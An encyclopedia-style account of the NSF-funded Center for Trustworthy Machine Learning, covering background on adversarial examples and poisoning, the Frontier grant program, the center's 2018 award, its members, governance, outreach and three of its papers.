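# The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning: its founding, its NSF Frontier award and its institutional structure

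## Machine-learning security and NSF's Frontier grants before 2018

The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML) is a group of researchers at six US universities who study attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, gave it a five-year grant of nearly $10 million that began in October 2018.

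Before NSF could fund the center, researchers had to show that machine-learning systems fail under attack, and NSF had to offer a class of award large enough to pay for it.

### How attacks on machine learning work

A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, such as thousands of pictures of handwritten digits, each labeled with the right answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers match the supplied ones as closely as possible. The weights then stay fixed, and the result is a trained model, a formula that takes in a new picture as a list of pixel values, called features, and produces an answer. Developers usually judge a model by how well it does on fresh examples of the same kind, which tells them little about how it handles inputs designed to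 make it fail.

An adversarial example is an input to which an attacker has deliberately made small changes so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker does not change the model itself. A linear model, the simplest kind, shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight of 0.01, adds up the results and accepts the input if the total score is above zero. The model accepts an input that scores 0.6. If the attacker lowers every feature by 0.1, each one contributes only 0.001 less, but across 1,000 features the score falls by 1.0, to −0.4. The model then rejects the input, although no single feature has changed much. Where a weight is negative, the attacker raises the feature instead, with the same effect.

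The attack shifts the score mainly because the direction of each change is chosen so that the effects add up. If the attacker moved each feature up or down by 0.1 at random, the effects would largely cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000). A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against someone who knows its weights. The shift also depends on the number of features. With ten features instead of 1,000, the same attack would move the score by only 0.01.

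The models that recognize images are usually deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple units. Most of a network's components are close to linear, although the network as a whole is far from it. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues wrote that attackers exploit two weaknesses, this underlying linearity and the network's imperfect generalization from a finite set of training examples.

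In a training-time attack, or poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns. For example, a spam filter might retrain itself on messages its users have sorted. If an attacker can get enough messages containing a certain phrase filed as harmless, training will lower the weight on that phrase, and later spam that contains it will get through. Inspecting the later messages for tampering would not help, because the fault is in the model's weights.

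An attacker can steal a model without access to its training data or weights by sending it inputs, recording the answers and building a copy from them. If the linear model above returns its exact score, 1,000 queries are enough, because the attacker can read off each feature's weight by setting that feature to 1 and all the others to 0. A model that returns only "accept" or "reject" is harder to copy, and the copy is usually approximate. Theft also makes other attacks easier, because the attacker can work out adversarial examples on the copy and then try them on the original.

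### What the future members had published by 2017

Patrick McDaniel, then at Penn State, later became CTML's director, and Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin-Madison became one of its founding members. Both co-wrote the 2015 paper with Nicolas Papernot, also at Penn State, and three others, one of them at the US Army Research Laboratory. They treated an attack as an optimization problem. Given an input X and a model F, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model return a chosen wrong answer Y*, so that F(X + δ) = Y*.

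Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network. Earlier methods took the gradients that training uses to correct the weights and used them to alter the input instead. Papernot and colleagues calculated how strongly each output of the network responds to each input feature, then changed the features that ranked as most useful to the attacker. They tested this on LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. The network classified the altered images as the attacker's chosen digit 97.1% of the time, with changes to an average of 4.02% of the features, or about 32 of an image's 784 pixels. Each image took less than a second to make. This attack changes a few features a lot, whereas the attack in the linear example changes all of them a little, so a defense that limits one kind of change may miss the other.

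The experiment favored the attacker, who knew the network's design and all its weights, and the images were small and simple. It showed that a network that reads digits well can be very easy to mislead, but not that an outsider could mislead a system in use. The team was explicit about this limit and ranked attackers by what they know, from one who has the training data and the full network down to one who has only seen some inputs and the matching outputs. They did not study attacks that tamper with training.

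Work on defenses followed quickly. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel, Jha and two others, describes training a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs, which makes the second less sensitive to small changes in its input. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, soon devised attacks that got past this defense.

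In 2017 McDaniel and Papernot wrote *Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses* with Dan Boneh of Stanford, another future member, and two others. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct answers, to the training data. The ensemble version takes some of those examples from other models, so that the network also learns to resist attacks that were not computed on itself. By 2017 David Evans of the University of Virginia had also written *Feature Squeezing* with two colleagues. Feature squeezing compares a model's answer on an input with its answer on a simplified copy, for instance one with fewer shades of color, and treats a large difference as a sign of tampering. Percy Liang of Stanford published *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* with Jacob Steinhardt and Pang Wei Koh in 2017. It gives upper limits on the damage that an attacker can do to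 certain simple models by poisoning their training data.

By late 2017 the future members had published on adversarial examples and poisoning, and some had already written together across universities. Most defenses addressed particular attacks, and distillation, which had done well against known attacks, failed against a new one. Few measures of robustness held against every attack of a given strength. These problems helped the members' case because they were a plausible subject for a long, shared research program, though they do not by themselves show that a center would do better than the smaller teams that had produced this work.

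### NSF and its security program

NSF is an independent federal agency that Congress created in 1950. It operates no laboratories itself and works mainly through grants to universities and other organizations. According to *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, the 2017 call for proposals that led to CTML, NSF received about 55,000 proposals a year and funded about 11,000. NSF provided roughly a quarter of federal support for basic research at academic institutions.

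In this kind of call, known as a solicitation, NSF sets the size of the grants, the rules for applicants and the criteria for review. Each proposal has a principal investigator (PI), the researcher responsible to NSF for the grant. If a project consists of several linked grants, a lead PI coordinates them. An NSF program officer usually sends the proposal to between three and ten outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). The experts' reviews are advisory; the program officer recommends an award or a refusal, and a division director acts on the recommendation.

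Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is NSF's main program for research on computer security and privacy. Its solicitations share that title, and NSF distinguishes them by number. SaTC grew out of Trustworthy Computing, a program in NSF's computer science directorate. The 2008 Trustworthy Computing solicitation had Small, Medium and Large projects, with Large ones starting at $1,200,001. When SaTC replaced that program, the social sciences and mathematics directorates joined, and the largest project class changed.

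### The Frontier class from 2012 to 2017

In the first SaTC solicitation, NSF 12-503, with deadlines in early 2012, NSF stopped funding Large projects and introduced Frontier projects, which could receive up to $10 million and last up to five years. NSF wanted them to involve several institutions and to give "high-level visibility to grand challenge research areas". NSF then dropped the category for three years before bringing it back with a much higher funding minimum.

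| Solicitation | Largest class | Total budget per project | Expected awards in that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 12-503, for 2012 | Frontier | $1,200,001 to $10 million | up to 2 |
| NSF 13-578, 2013 | Frontier | $1,200,001 to $10 million | 2 |
| NSF 14-599, 2014 | Large | $1,200,001 to $3 million | 6 |
| NSF 17-576, 2017 | Frontier | $5 million to $10 million | 1 or 2 |

NSF made two Frontier awards in 2012. The International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley led the larger project and shared $10 million with its partners to study the social and economic side of cybercrime. Harvard University led the other, which received about $5 million for tools to share research data without exposing the people the data describe.

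NSF made three more awards in 2013, totaling about $20 million. Dartmouth College led a $10 million project on the security of health technology, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill led a project on cloud computing, and Carnegie Mellon University led a project on website privacy policies.

The 2014 awards went to two groups. Boston University led one, the Modular Approach to Cloud Security, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Connecticut and Northeastern University as partners. According to Boston University's *Securing the Cloud*, the grant was $10 million over five years, including $5.3 million for Boston University. The team planned to build a secure cloud system from separate components, each proven secure on its own. Boston University's *NSF announces two Frontier-scale projects* says the team would test the components on the Massachusetts Open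 Cloud, a public cloud that researchers from Boston University and several other universities were then building.

The second 2014 award, of about $5 million, created the Center for Encrypted Functionalities, led by the University of California, Los Angeles. The center studied encryption that hides how a program works while leaving the program usable. Its other members were Stanford, Columbia, the University of Texas at Austin and Johns Hopkins (Norman, 2014, *Expanding the Breadth and Impact of Cybersecurity and Privacy Research*). NSF had thus used a Frontier grant to set up a center before it funded the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. None of these seven projects focused on the security of machine learning.

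In the 2014 solicitation, NSF replaced Frontier projects with Large ones of up to $3 million. This changed the size of the teams more than the total funding, since six Large awards at the maximum would cost $18 million and two Frontier awards at the maximum would cost $20 million. Large was still the top class in the 2016 solicitation, NSF 16-580. Within SaTC, a group that wanted to run a center on machine-learning security in those years would have had to do it with less than a third of what CTML later received.

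In its budget request for fiscal 2018, NSF planned to resume soliciting "center-scale" Frontier projects, although it requested $113.75 million for SaTC as a whole, less than the $129.78 million it had spent in fiscal 2016.

### What NSF asked for in 2017

The new solicitation, NSF 17-576, set a minimum of $5 million for Frontier projects and a maximum of $1.2 million for Medium projects, with no class in between. NSF still expected most awards to be Small or Medium, with about 50 Small awards, 25 Medium awards, ten education awards and one or two Frontier awards. One Frontier grant at the maximum would use as much money as 20 Small or eight Medium grants at theirs.

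NSF asked Frontier applicants to address a grand challenge in cybersecurity with a team that spanned several disciplines, organizations or institutions. The project needed a long-term vision and aims that a collection of Small or Medium projects with similar resources could not achieve. Reviewers had to comment on whether its scope justified the investment. The 2013 solicitation had already set the same requirement for aims, but it also said that a Frontier project could be a deep effort on a single problem in a single discipline. The 2017 Frontier rules omitted that statement and added new management and outreach duties.

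NSF's solicitation did not include machine learning among its research topics, which ranged from access control to usability, or among the 24 subject labels from which applicants chose a review panel. Two of the topics were close to machine-learning security. Under data science, NSF invited work on secure ways to manage and analyze data. Under intrusion detection, it mentioned attacks on "datasets, algorithms, software, sensors", a phrase broad enough to cover poisoning. NSF also stated that the list was open-ended, so a proposal on adversarial examples was admissible, but applicants had to argue for the subject's importance without support from the solicitation.

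NSF discouraged research that was mainly about developing attack techniques that could harm existing systems, so a team that studied attacks had good reason to present them as a way to build and measure defenses. NSF also asked applicants to state their threat model, meaning what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The ranking of attackers in the 2015 paper was already a threat model of this kind.

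Frontier proposals were due between October 13 and October 20, 2017. When NSF revised the solicitation in 2018, it held no Frontier competition for the following fiscal year, and its topic descriptions still did not mention attacks on machine learning. NSF first mentioned them in the 2019 solicitation, a year after CTML's award. It expanded the data science topic to include machine learning and artificial intelligence, and listed data poisoning and "adversarial instances" among the threats to study.

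## The October 2018 award: money, universities and mission

### From proposal to announcement

CTML's founders applied during the October 2017 window for Frontier proposals. NSF required them to speak to a program officer beforehand about whether the project suited a competition of this size. The agency tries to decide within six months but may take longer on large or complex proposals. CTML's grants started on October 1, 2018, almost a year after the window closed.

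The public announcement followed on October 24, 2018. EnterpriseTech's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018) and UC San Diego's *$10M grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2018) reported the award the same day.

NSF had expected to make one or two Frontier awards that year, and CTML was almost certainly the only one. NSF's announcement, *NSF announces $78.2 million to support frontiers of cybersecurity, privacy research*, has a single Frontier center in its headline and mentions no other Frontier project. A second award would have been worth at least $5 million, so NSF would have had little reason to leave it out. CPS-VO, a website with pages on NSF-funded security projects, also has a list of Frontier projects, *Frontier*, with six entries for CTML, one for each university, and no other project from 2018. This is weaker evidence, because the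 list is missing some earlier Frontier projects, such as Boston University's.

### The size of the award

CTML's total of $9,979,647 was $20,353 below the maximum for a Frontier project. It was about 13% of the $78.2 million that NSF announced for more than 225 new projects. Campus Technology's *NSF Invests in Cybersecurity Research* (2018) identifies CTML as the largest of these projects. The others averaged about $0.3 million each.

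The yearly difference was smaller. CTML had about $2 million a year for five years, shared among six universities. A Small project could last up to three years, and $0.3 million over three years is $0.1 million a year, a twentieth of CTML's rate. NSF put more than $160 million into security and privacy in fiscal 2018, so CTML's yearly average was about 1% of that.

NSF also funded smaller teams on the same subject. CPS-VO's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* describes a Small project that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began in August 2018. Columbia University began its part of a Medium project on ways to test, verify and debug neural networks that same month, according to CPS-VO's *Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network Based AI*. NSF limited Small awards to $500,000 and Medium awards to $1.2 million.

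The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates that about 6% of NSF's yearly funding for artificial intelligence went to robustness, and 10% to 15% went to trustworthy AI as a whole, which also includes privacy, fairness and interpretability. The estimate is rough because it is based on a random sample of grants from 2018 to 2022, which can easily miss or overcount a few very large awards.

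### Six linked grants

The University of West Georgia's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes the two forms of joint proposal that NSF accepts. In one, a single university applies for a single award and passes money to its partners through subawards that it administers. In the other, each university applies for its own award at the same time. CTML's founders chose separate awards.

The lead university, here Penn State, first links the proposals in NSF's online system. According to the University of Utah's *NSF Collaborative Proposals*, each university then submits its own proposal and receives its own number, but the project as a whole gets none. East Carolina University's *Create NSF Collaborative Proposal* explains that the lead's proposal must contain the full package that reviewers read. For a Frontier project, this included a project description of up to 20 pages, a collaboration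 plan and a list of the people involved at every university.

The reviewers therefore judged CTML as one project, and the $10 million limit applied to the six budgets together. If one university had missed the deadline, NSF could have returned the whole set without review.

After approving the project, NSF made a separate grant to each university, each with its own PI. Each PI must file an annual report. If a report is missing, NSF delays further payments on that grant and holds up other pending proposals from the same researchers. Other duties apply to the Frontier project as a whole, such as sending at least one representative to the SaTC program's meeting every other year.

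This form gives the lead less power than subawards would. McDaniel could coordinate the research and manage Penn State's own grant, but he could not withhold money from a partner or move it between universities, because NSF paid each one directly. The partners' funding was therefore safer, and McDaniel had to run the center largely by agreement.

Each row of the table below stands for one of the six original grants.

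| University | Founding members | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Penn State (lead) | Patrick McDaniel | Computer security |
| Stanford | Dan Boneh, Percy Liang | Cryptography and security (Boneh); machine learning and language processing (Liang) |
| UC San Diego | Kamalika Chaudhuri | Theory of machine learning, privacy |
| University of Virginia | David Evans | Computer security |
| University of Wisconsin-Madison | Somesh Jha | Computer security, formal methods |
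| UC Berkeley | Dawn Song | Computer security, deep learning |

The six grants shared a title and an abstract. Virginia's and Berkeley's both ran from October 1, 2018 to September 30, 2023, according to CPS-VO's separate pages for them, each titled *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*. NSF later added a seventh grant, to Wisconsin, which began in October 2022 according to HigherGov's *End-to-end trustworthiness of machine-learning systems*.

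Public sources give different figures for Penn State's share. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists $2,954,421 for Penn State's grant, award 1805310. The university's own record, *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, lists $4,971,520 and an end date one month later than those of the other grants.

The lower figure was most likely a first installment. Grantome lists it under fiscal 2018, and NSF's call allowed continuing grants, which the agency pays in stages. Supplements are a less likely explanation for the difference of about $2 million, because the kind the call describes, for undergraduate researchers, came to at most $8,000 per student per year.

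If $4,971,520 was the planned amount, Penn State had almost exactly half of the total. The other five grants would have come to about $5.0 million, an average of $1.0 million each, which is within the range for a Medium project. Some of Penn State's larger share may have paid for running the center, since NSF required every Frontier budget to include funding for a project director or coordinator.

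### The founding members

Penn State named seven founding members at six universities, and the UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* listed the same people. UC San Diego published two copies of its release. The engineering school's copy gives the number of universities as six, while the copy on the main news site gives it as seven but names the same six. The writer may have counted people instead of universities, since Stanford had two members.

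McDaniel and Jha had helped develop both the 2015 attack on digit-reading networks and the distillation defense that later failed. Jha also had experience in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. Evans had worked on detecting tampered inputs with feature squeezing. Song, a security researcher who had moved into deep learning, spoke about trustworthy machine learning at a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The National Academies' *Plenary Session* (2019) records her talk.

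Boneh came from cryptography, where researchers usually state what an attacker can do and then try to prove that no such attacker succeeds. Open Philanthropy, a private US grantmaker, also supported his work on machine learning, recommending a gift of $100,000 to Stanford for research by Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. It gave Tramèr's ability as one of its main reasons, and valued the field for examining how models perform in the worst case.

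Liang and Chaudhuri came from machine learning. Liang's upper limits on the damage from poisoning were an early example of the guarantees the center wanted. Chaudhuri and her colleagues had studied nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label a new input according to the most similar examples in the training data. UC San Diego reported their finding that more training data makes certain classifiers of this type more robust. This suggested that some vulnerability comes from a shortage of data, which a developer can sometimes fix.

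McDaniel described the members as senior faculty and rising stars from security, machine learning and statistics, and he expected new ideas to come from contact between these communities. Five of the seven worked mainly in security, so the group was well suited to testing and breaking defenses, which the field needed after the failure of distillation. It was narrower than the grant abstract's "multidisciplinary" might suggest. All seven were computer scientists, even though part of their program dealt with fake content, whose harm depends heavily on how people respond to it.

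### The mission and its three directions

In the abstract for the grants, the founders wrote that CTML would seek a scientific understanding of the risks inherent in machine learning and develop tools, metrics and methods to manage them. They divided the work into three directions by type of attack and planned to pursue all three in parallel.

The members would look for ways to defend trained models against adversarial examples. They also wanted formally grounded measures of robustness and a better understanding of the resources attacks require and their limits.

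The linear model in the previous section illustrates such a measure. Its 1,000 features each have a weight of 0.01, so an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can lower the score from 0.6 by at most 1,000 × 0.01 × ε, or 10ε. The score stays above zero as long as ε is less than 0.06, so below that limit no attack of this kind can succeed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Testing known attacks cannot give that assurance. For a deep network, the exact limit is usually too hard to compute, so researchers try to prove that a smaller value is safe. That value can be too small to be useful.

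The members wanted similar measures for poisoning attacks, which corrupt training data, and new training methods that work even when some of the data is corrupt. One such measure might be how far a model's error rate can rise if an attacker controls 3% of its training examples.

**Abuse of advanced models.** This direction combined two different problems. One was the misuse of generative models, which produce new content such as images or text, to make convincing fakes. The model works as designed, but its output harms other people. The other problem was model theft, which harms the model's owner. NSF's press summary of this direction mentioned only generative models, but the abstract covers both problems.

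On a later slide, the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning listed the problems behind this program, including a fragmented understanding of threats, attackers who adapt to get around defenses, a lack of strong provable guarantees, and the danger that "synthetic reality" poses to society. Earlier work on defenses had already exposed the first three. Fake content fits less well with the rest, because a proof that a classifier resists small changes to its input does little to stop someone from using a different model to make a false video.

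The program was narrower than the center's name suggests. Chaudhuri's group worked on learning from sensitive data without exposing it and on learning from biased samples, but privacy and fairness are not among the three directions. As used in the abstract, "trustworthy" mostly means secure against a deliberate attacker or abuser.

### Whether defenses could come before deployment

In the National Science Foundation announcement, McDaniel also described a unique opportunity to develop robust learning algorithms "before machine learning is widely deployed in critical systems".

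It is easier to choose a robust training method before a system goes into service, because many defenses, including adversarial training, change a model's weights. A hospital or bank that already relies on a model would have to retrain it, test it again and perhaps accept lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

However, machine learning was already being deployed. Penn State's announcement of the center listed financial systems, self-driving cars and network monitoring tools among the critical systems adopting it. The MIT team wrote in its 2018 abstract that machine learning was rapidly becoming a critical part of life, in areas from health care to financial services. NSF warned that attackers could evade models that detect malware. Chaudhuri justified the research by pointing to how common machine learning had become, though most of her examples, such as online shopping and internet search,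 were less critical.

McDaniel said "widely", so his claim is easier to defend as one about the extent of adoption. Neither he nor NSF said in these announcements how many critical systems used machine learning, so it is hard to tell how much of the opportunity remained in 2018. The grants also ran until the autumn of 2023, so his argument holds only if adoption stayed limited for several years or useful results arrived well before the grants ended.

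Even if the opportunity had partly passed, the case for funding the research was no weaker, since systems already in use need protection sooner. But the priorities would change, because operators of existing systems benefit most from defenses they can add without retraining, such as feature squeezing. New training methods mainly help systems not yet built. The abstract covers both kinds of work, but its emphasis on new training methods and formal guarantees fits McDaniel's view that there was still time.

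Early research also has a drawback. Before a technology is in wide use, researchers have few real attacks to study, so they must guess what attackers will want and know. If they guess wrong, their guarantees may not cover the changes that real attackers make.

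## How the center was governed from Penn State, 2018 to 2022

Patrick McDaniel directed CTML from Penn State until he moved to Wisconsin in 2022. He could not withhold money from his partners, so the center depended on their cooperation. NSF's rules for Frontier projects formalized that cooperation.

### What NSF required and who checked it

The founders explained how they would work together in a collaboration plan of up to two pages, which NSF required in every Frontier proposal. NSF returned proposals unread if they lacked one. It suggested that applicants describe each person's role, how the project would be managed across universities, how researchers would meet and share work, and which budget lines would pay for this coordination. Its examples included yearly workshops, exchanges of graduate students and shared software repositories.

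The plan also had to describe the duties of the paid project director or coordinator, who would help with management. Outside reviewers commented on whether the plan showed that the investigators would work well together. They also considered whether the lead PIs had set aside enough time for both leadership and their own research.

Frontier applicants also needed a plan for broadening participation in computing. NSF was trying out this requirement in 2017, and within SaTC only Frontier projects had to meet it. The plan had to set out concrete steps to include underrepresented groups, such as women, several ethnic minorities and people with disabilities, and explain how the results would be evaluated. Reviewers considered whether the plan could have a measurable effect. The members could act individually or through existing institutions and community groups, so the center did not have to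 create its own programs.

Once the grants began, NSF relied mostly on the researchers' own accounts. Each PI's annual report to the program officer covered accomplishments, participants and publications, and was due at least 90 days before the end of the current budget period. By submitting the report, the PI certified that it was accurate. After a grant ends, the PI has 120 days to submit a final report and a short public summary, which NSF posts on its website unedited. The 2017 call mentions no outside review of Frontier projects in progress. Grantome lists Phillip Regalia as the program officer for Penn State's grant, so McDaniel's reports would have gone to him unless NSF later reassigned the grant.

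The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning presented a poster at the SaTC program's June 2022 meeting in Arlington, Virginia, one of the meetings it was required to attend. The poster is the center's fullest public account of its people and activities. A one-page slide with a similar summary has the heading of a November 2015 meeting, almost three years before the center existed. The heading must be a mistake, because the slide cites documents from 2020 and 2021, and CPS-VO files it under the 2022 meeting.

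### Who ran the center

The poster lists the seven investigators and Amy Hasan of Penn State, who is also the contact on the slide. Neither document gives her title, but she was probably the coordinator NSF required to assist with management, since she is the only person listed who was not an investigator.

UC San Diego described Chaudhuri as the leader of its part of the research, and the separate grants imply the same arrangement at the other institutions. The founders wrote in their abstract that a "cross-disciplinary team" led the center. This suggests that the investigators made the main decisions together, but the public documents contain no account of how they chose priorities or settled disagreements.

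The announcement, the abstract, the slide and the poster do not mention an executive committee or an advisory board. NSF required neither, though applicants who had an advisory committee had to list its members in the proposal. The public grant records include neither such a list nor the collaboration plan, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the center's membership advised McDaniel. Seven researchers, some of whom had already written papers together, could probably manage without a formal board. A board would have been more useful for judging whether the center was keeping its promises, because NSF did little checking of its own after the award.

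### The change at Berkeley

The membership changed once between the 2018 announcement and the 2022 poster. Dawn Song represented Berkeley in 2018, and Jacob Steinhardt had replaced her by June 2022.

The change had probably happened by the middle of 2021. The center's *Outreach & Education* web page, which advertises a camp in June 2021, lists courses taught by the center's investigators. The three Berkeley courses are on robust statistics, nonparametric statistics and drawing inferences from data. These subjects fit Steinhardt, who works in Berkeley's statistics department, much better than Song, whose fields were computer security and deep learning.

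The center's documents give no reason for the change. Berkeley held its own grant, so it would have proposed the new investigator and NSF would have approved the choice. McDaniel had no formal power over the decision.

Replacing Song with Steinhardt moved the center slightly away from security and toward machine learning, leaving four members who worked mainly in security instead of five. Steinhardt had co-written the 2017 paper with Liang on limits to the damage poisoning can do, so he strengthened the center's work on training-time attacks.

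### Promised and delivered outreach

The table compares the outreach that Penn State announced in 2018 with the activities on the center's web page and 2022 poster.

| Promise in 2018 | Record by June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Massive open online course | University courses, a short course at a security school and a webinar on YouTube, but no open online course |
| Annual conference | One conference, planned for 2023 |
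| Joint summer school for underrepresented students, graduate students and researchers | A description of the format, without dates or attendance |
| Webinars for high-school girls through She++, a group that introduces girls to computer science | One webinar, with no stated audience, and work with a different group, Girls Who Code |
| Outreach to policymakers | A federal report, a US-German document and a briefing on deepfakes |

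The summer school is the hardest item to assess. UC San Diego reported in October 2018 that the center's researchers were already involved in a summer school for underrepresented groups and holding webinars for high-school students. But the center's 2021 web page still describes the graduate summer school mainly as a plan. It would bring researchers together for short courses on subjects such as training-time attacks, following the model of an earlier school at the University of Pennsylvania. The 2022 poster lists summer camps but no summer school.

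The pandemic may have delayed a school that depended on meeting in person. The 2021 camp, a Penn State program for middle-school students that McDaniel planned to take part in, was held online. But the pandemic does not explain the missing online course, which would have been easier to offer then than most of the other activities.

The center also did outreach that it had not announced. In 2019 it ran or supported a week of training for middle and high school teachers. Members worked with AI4ALL, a program for underrepresented high school students, in San Francisco in 2020 and 2021, and with Girls Who Code in 2021 and 2022. According to the poster, summer camps for girls and underrepresented children were under way at all the universities.

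Five undergraduates had done research at Penn State, four of them women, and eight at Virginia, two of them women. The poster also lists "1 female at UCSD & Stanford", which could mean one student or one at each university. The total was 14 or 15, and about half were women. The poster lists no undergraduates at Wisconsin or Berkeley.

These are the only attendance figures on the poster, and they are small for a center with nearly $10 million. NSF also wanted a measurable effect on underrepresentation, which attendance figures do not show. The center may have given NSF better evidence in its annual reports, but its public record does not show whether any of the high-school students went on to study computing.

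The promised conference came late, in 2023. The poster lists that year's IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning under the center's impact on education but does not describe the center's role. Penn State's *NSF Student Travel Grant for 2023 IEEE Conference* calls it the first stand-alone conference on the subject and records $15,000 from NSF to help 15 graduate students attend. The organizers had to reserve at least a quarter of the money for underrepresented groups and first-time attendees.

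This travel grant was separate from CTML's funding. It shows that Penn State supported the event, but not that the center organized or paid for it. Even if the center did both, the conference began only in the last year of a five-year grant that was supposed to include one every year.

### Advice to government

The center has a stronger record with policymakers, though much of it is due to McDaniel. In June 2019 he and John Launchbury of the software company Galois led a three-day workshop on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity for the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates US science policy. According to Small (2019), in *Professor leads national workshop, authors cybersecurity report for White House*, the White House approached McDaniel largely because he had helped to set up CTML. Small was writing for Penn State, which had an interest in stressing the center's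 importance.

McDaniel and Launchbury then wrote a report on the discussions, which the center dates to 2020. The discussions covered weaknesses in AI systems, the lack of an engineering discipline comparable to civil engineering, and how hard it is for people to use these systems securely. McDaniel told Small that he was surprised by how long the experts spent on whether people would trust the technology. CTML was not well equipped to study that question because it had no social scientists among its investigators.

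The workshop was also meant to help the government decide where to spend money on AI security. McDaniel argued for more investment in a field where he already held a large grant. Researchers commonly advise the agencies that fund them, but his recommendation is not independent evidence that the field needed more money.

The center also lists a 2021 document on the future of cybersecurity and machine learning, prepared for NSF and the German Research Foundation (DFG), and a 2020 public briefing on deepfakes and disinformation. The briefing is one of the few activities on the poster that deal with fake content, which is part of the center's third research direction.

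### Whether the members worked together

NSF had funded a center because it expected the members to achieve more together than separate teams could. By June 2022 the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning counted more than 50 publications and 65 keynotes and distinguished lectures. That is about two publications a year for each of the seven investigators. The slide with these totals does not show how many publications had authors at more than one of the center's universities, which would better measure joint work.

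The poster describes three studies, all published in 2021. They are a small sample, and a favorable one because the center chose them. All three deal with altered or unusual inputs to trained models, and none with poisoning, fake content or model theft. Only one has authors from more than one of the center's universities.

#### Rules that limit an attacker

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, five researchers at Penn State, including McDaniel, and one at the US Army Research Laboratory asked how freely attackers can alter data. An attacker can change any pixel in an image, but many other kinds of data follow rules. For example, internet traffic carries markers called flags if it uses the TCP protocol but not if it uses UDP, so a system could discard an altered record that combined UDP with TCP flags.

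*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) used an algorithm to learn such rules from examples. The algorithm started with every possible rule of a certain form and removed each one that a real example broke. This left 5,330 rules for a network traffic dataset and 1,995 for one of legitimate and phishing websites. The team then altered test examples with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes features in many small steps. Up to 82% of the altered examples broke the rules.

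The team next used a solver, a program for logic problems, to repair these examples by changing up to a fifth of their features. The repairs often undid the attack, and on the phishing data they restored as much as 34% of the model's accuracy. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because the team counted an example as correctly classified if the solver could not repair it. About 40% of the PGD examples in the phishing data fell into this group. The gain is therefore realistic only for a system that checks the rules and rejects inputs that break them.

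Attackers can also adapt, and the rules were a much smaller obstacle to an attack designed with them in mind. The team designed one that changes a single feature at a time, similar to the 2015 attack on digit-reading networks, which changed only a few features. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of its rule-breaking examples.

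#### Detecting unusual inputs

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and two colleagues, all at Wisconsin, wrote the second paper, *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020). They built a detector that can be added to an existing neural network without retraining it. At each layer of the network, the detector finds the normal examples most similar to the new input and checks which classes they belong to. Suppose the network labels an altered picture of a cat as a dog. If those examples' classes at several layers are unusual for a dog but typical for a cat, the detector combines these signs into a score and flags the picture.

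The team compared the method with five others on standard sets of small images, using three known attacks and one they designed to fool detectors like theirs. Their detector did best in almost all cases. One other method had higher average precision against the new attack on a set of house-number images, although the Wisconsin method did better on the smallest changes when the team limited the rate of false alarms. In a separate test on unfamiliar kinds of images, a method trained on examples of such images did better than the Wisconsin detector, which trains only on normal inputs. Training only on normal inputs is more realistic when nobody knows what the unusual ones will look like.

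The center paid for only part of this work. Only Jha credited the Frontier grant, and the other authors listed different funding.

#### How much data a robust model needs

Jha at Wisconsin worked with Chaudhuri and Robi Bhattacharjee at UC San Diego on the cross-campus study, *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020). They proved how many training examples a linear model needs if it must also resist attack. They assumed that a straight boundary separates the two classes so well that no attacker who moves an input by up to a distance *r* can push it across.

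Let *n* be the number of training examples and *d* the number of features. With a suitable method, the expected error on ordinary inputs falls in proportion to 1/*n*, regardless of *d*. The robust error also counts inputs that an attacker could get misclassified. For any training method, there are data of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least proportional to *d*/*n*. With 1,000 features instead of ten, a robust model can therefore need about 100 times as many examples, while an ordinary one needs no more than before.

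The problem becomes much easier if there is extra space between the classes. If the data have a diameter of Δ and the gap exceeds *r* by γ, a method exists whose robust error is at most proportional to Δ²/(γ²*n*), a limit that no longer depends on the number of features. When γ is a tenth of Δ, the limit is proportional to 100/*n* for ten features or ten thousand. The poster leaves out the *d* and presents the error rates as numbers of examples, which hides the proven difference. The result applies mainly to linear models, so it does not show how much data a deep network needs.

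#### What the papers reveal about collaboration

One of the three papers had authors from more than one campus, which is weak evidence that the center produced joint work. The center had good reason to feature collaborations at an NSF meeting, although it may have chosen these papers to cover different research methods. Shared meetings and advice could also have improved the single-campus papers without adding authors from other campuses.

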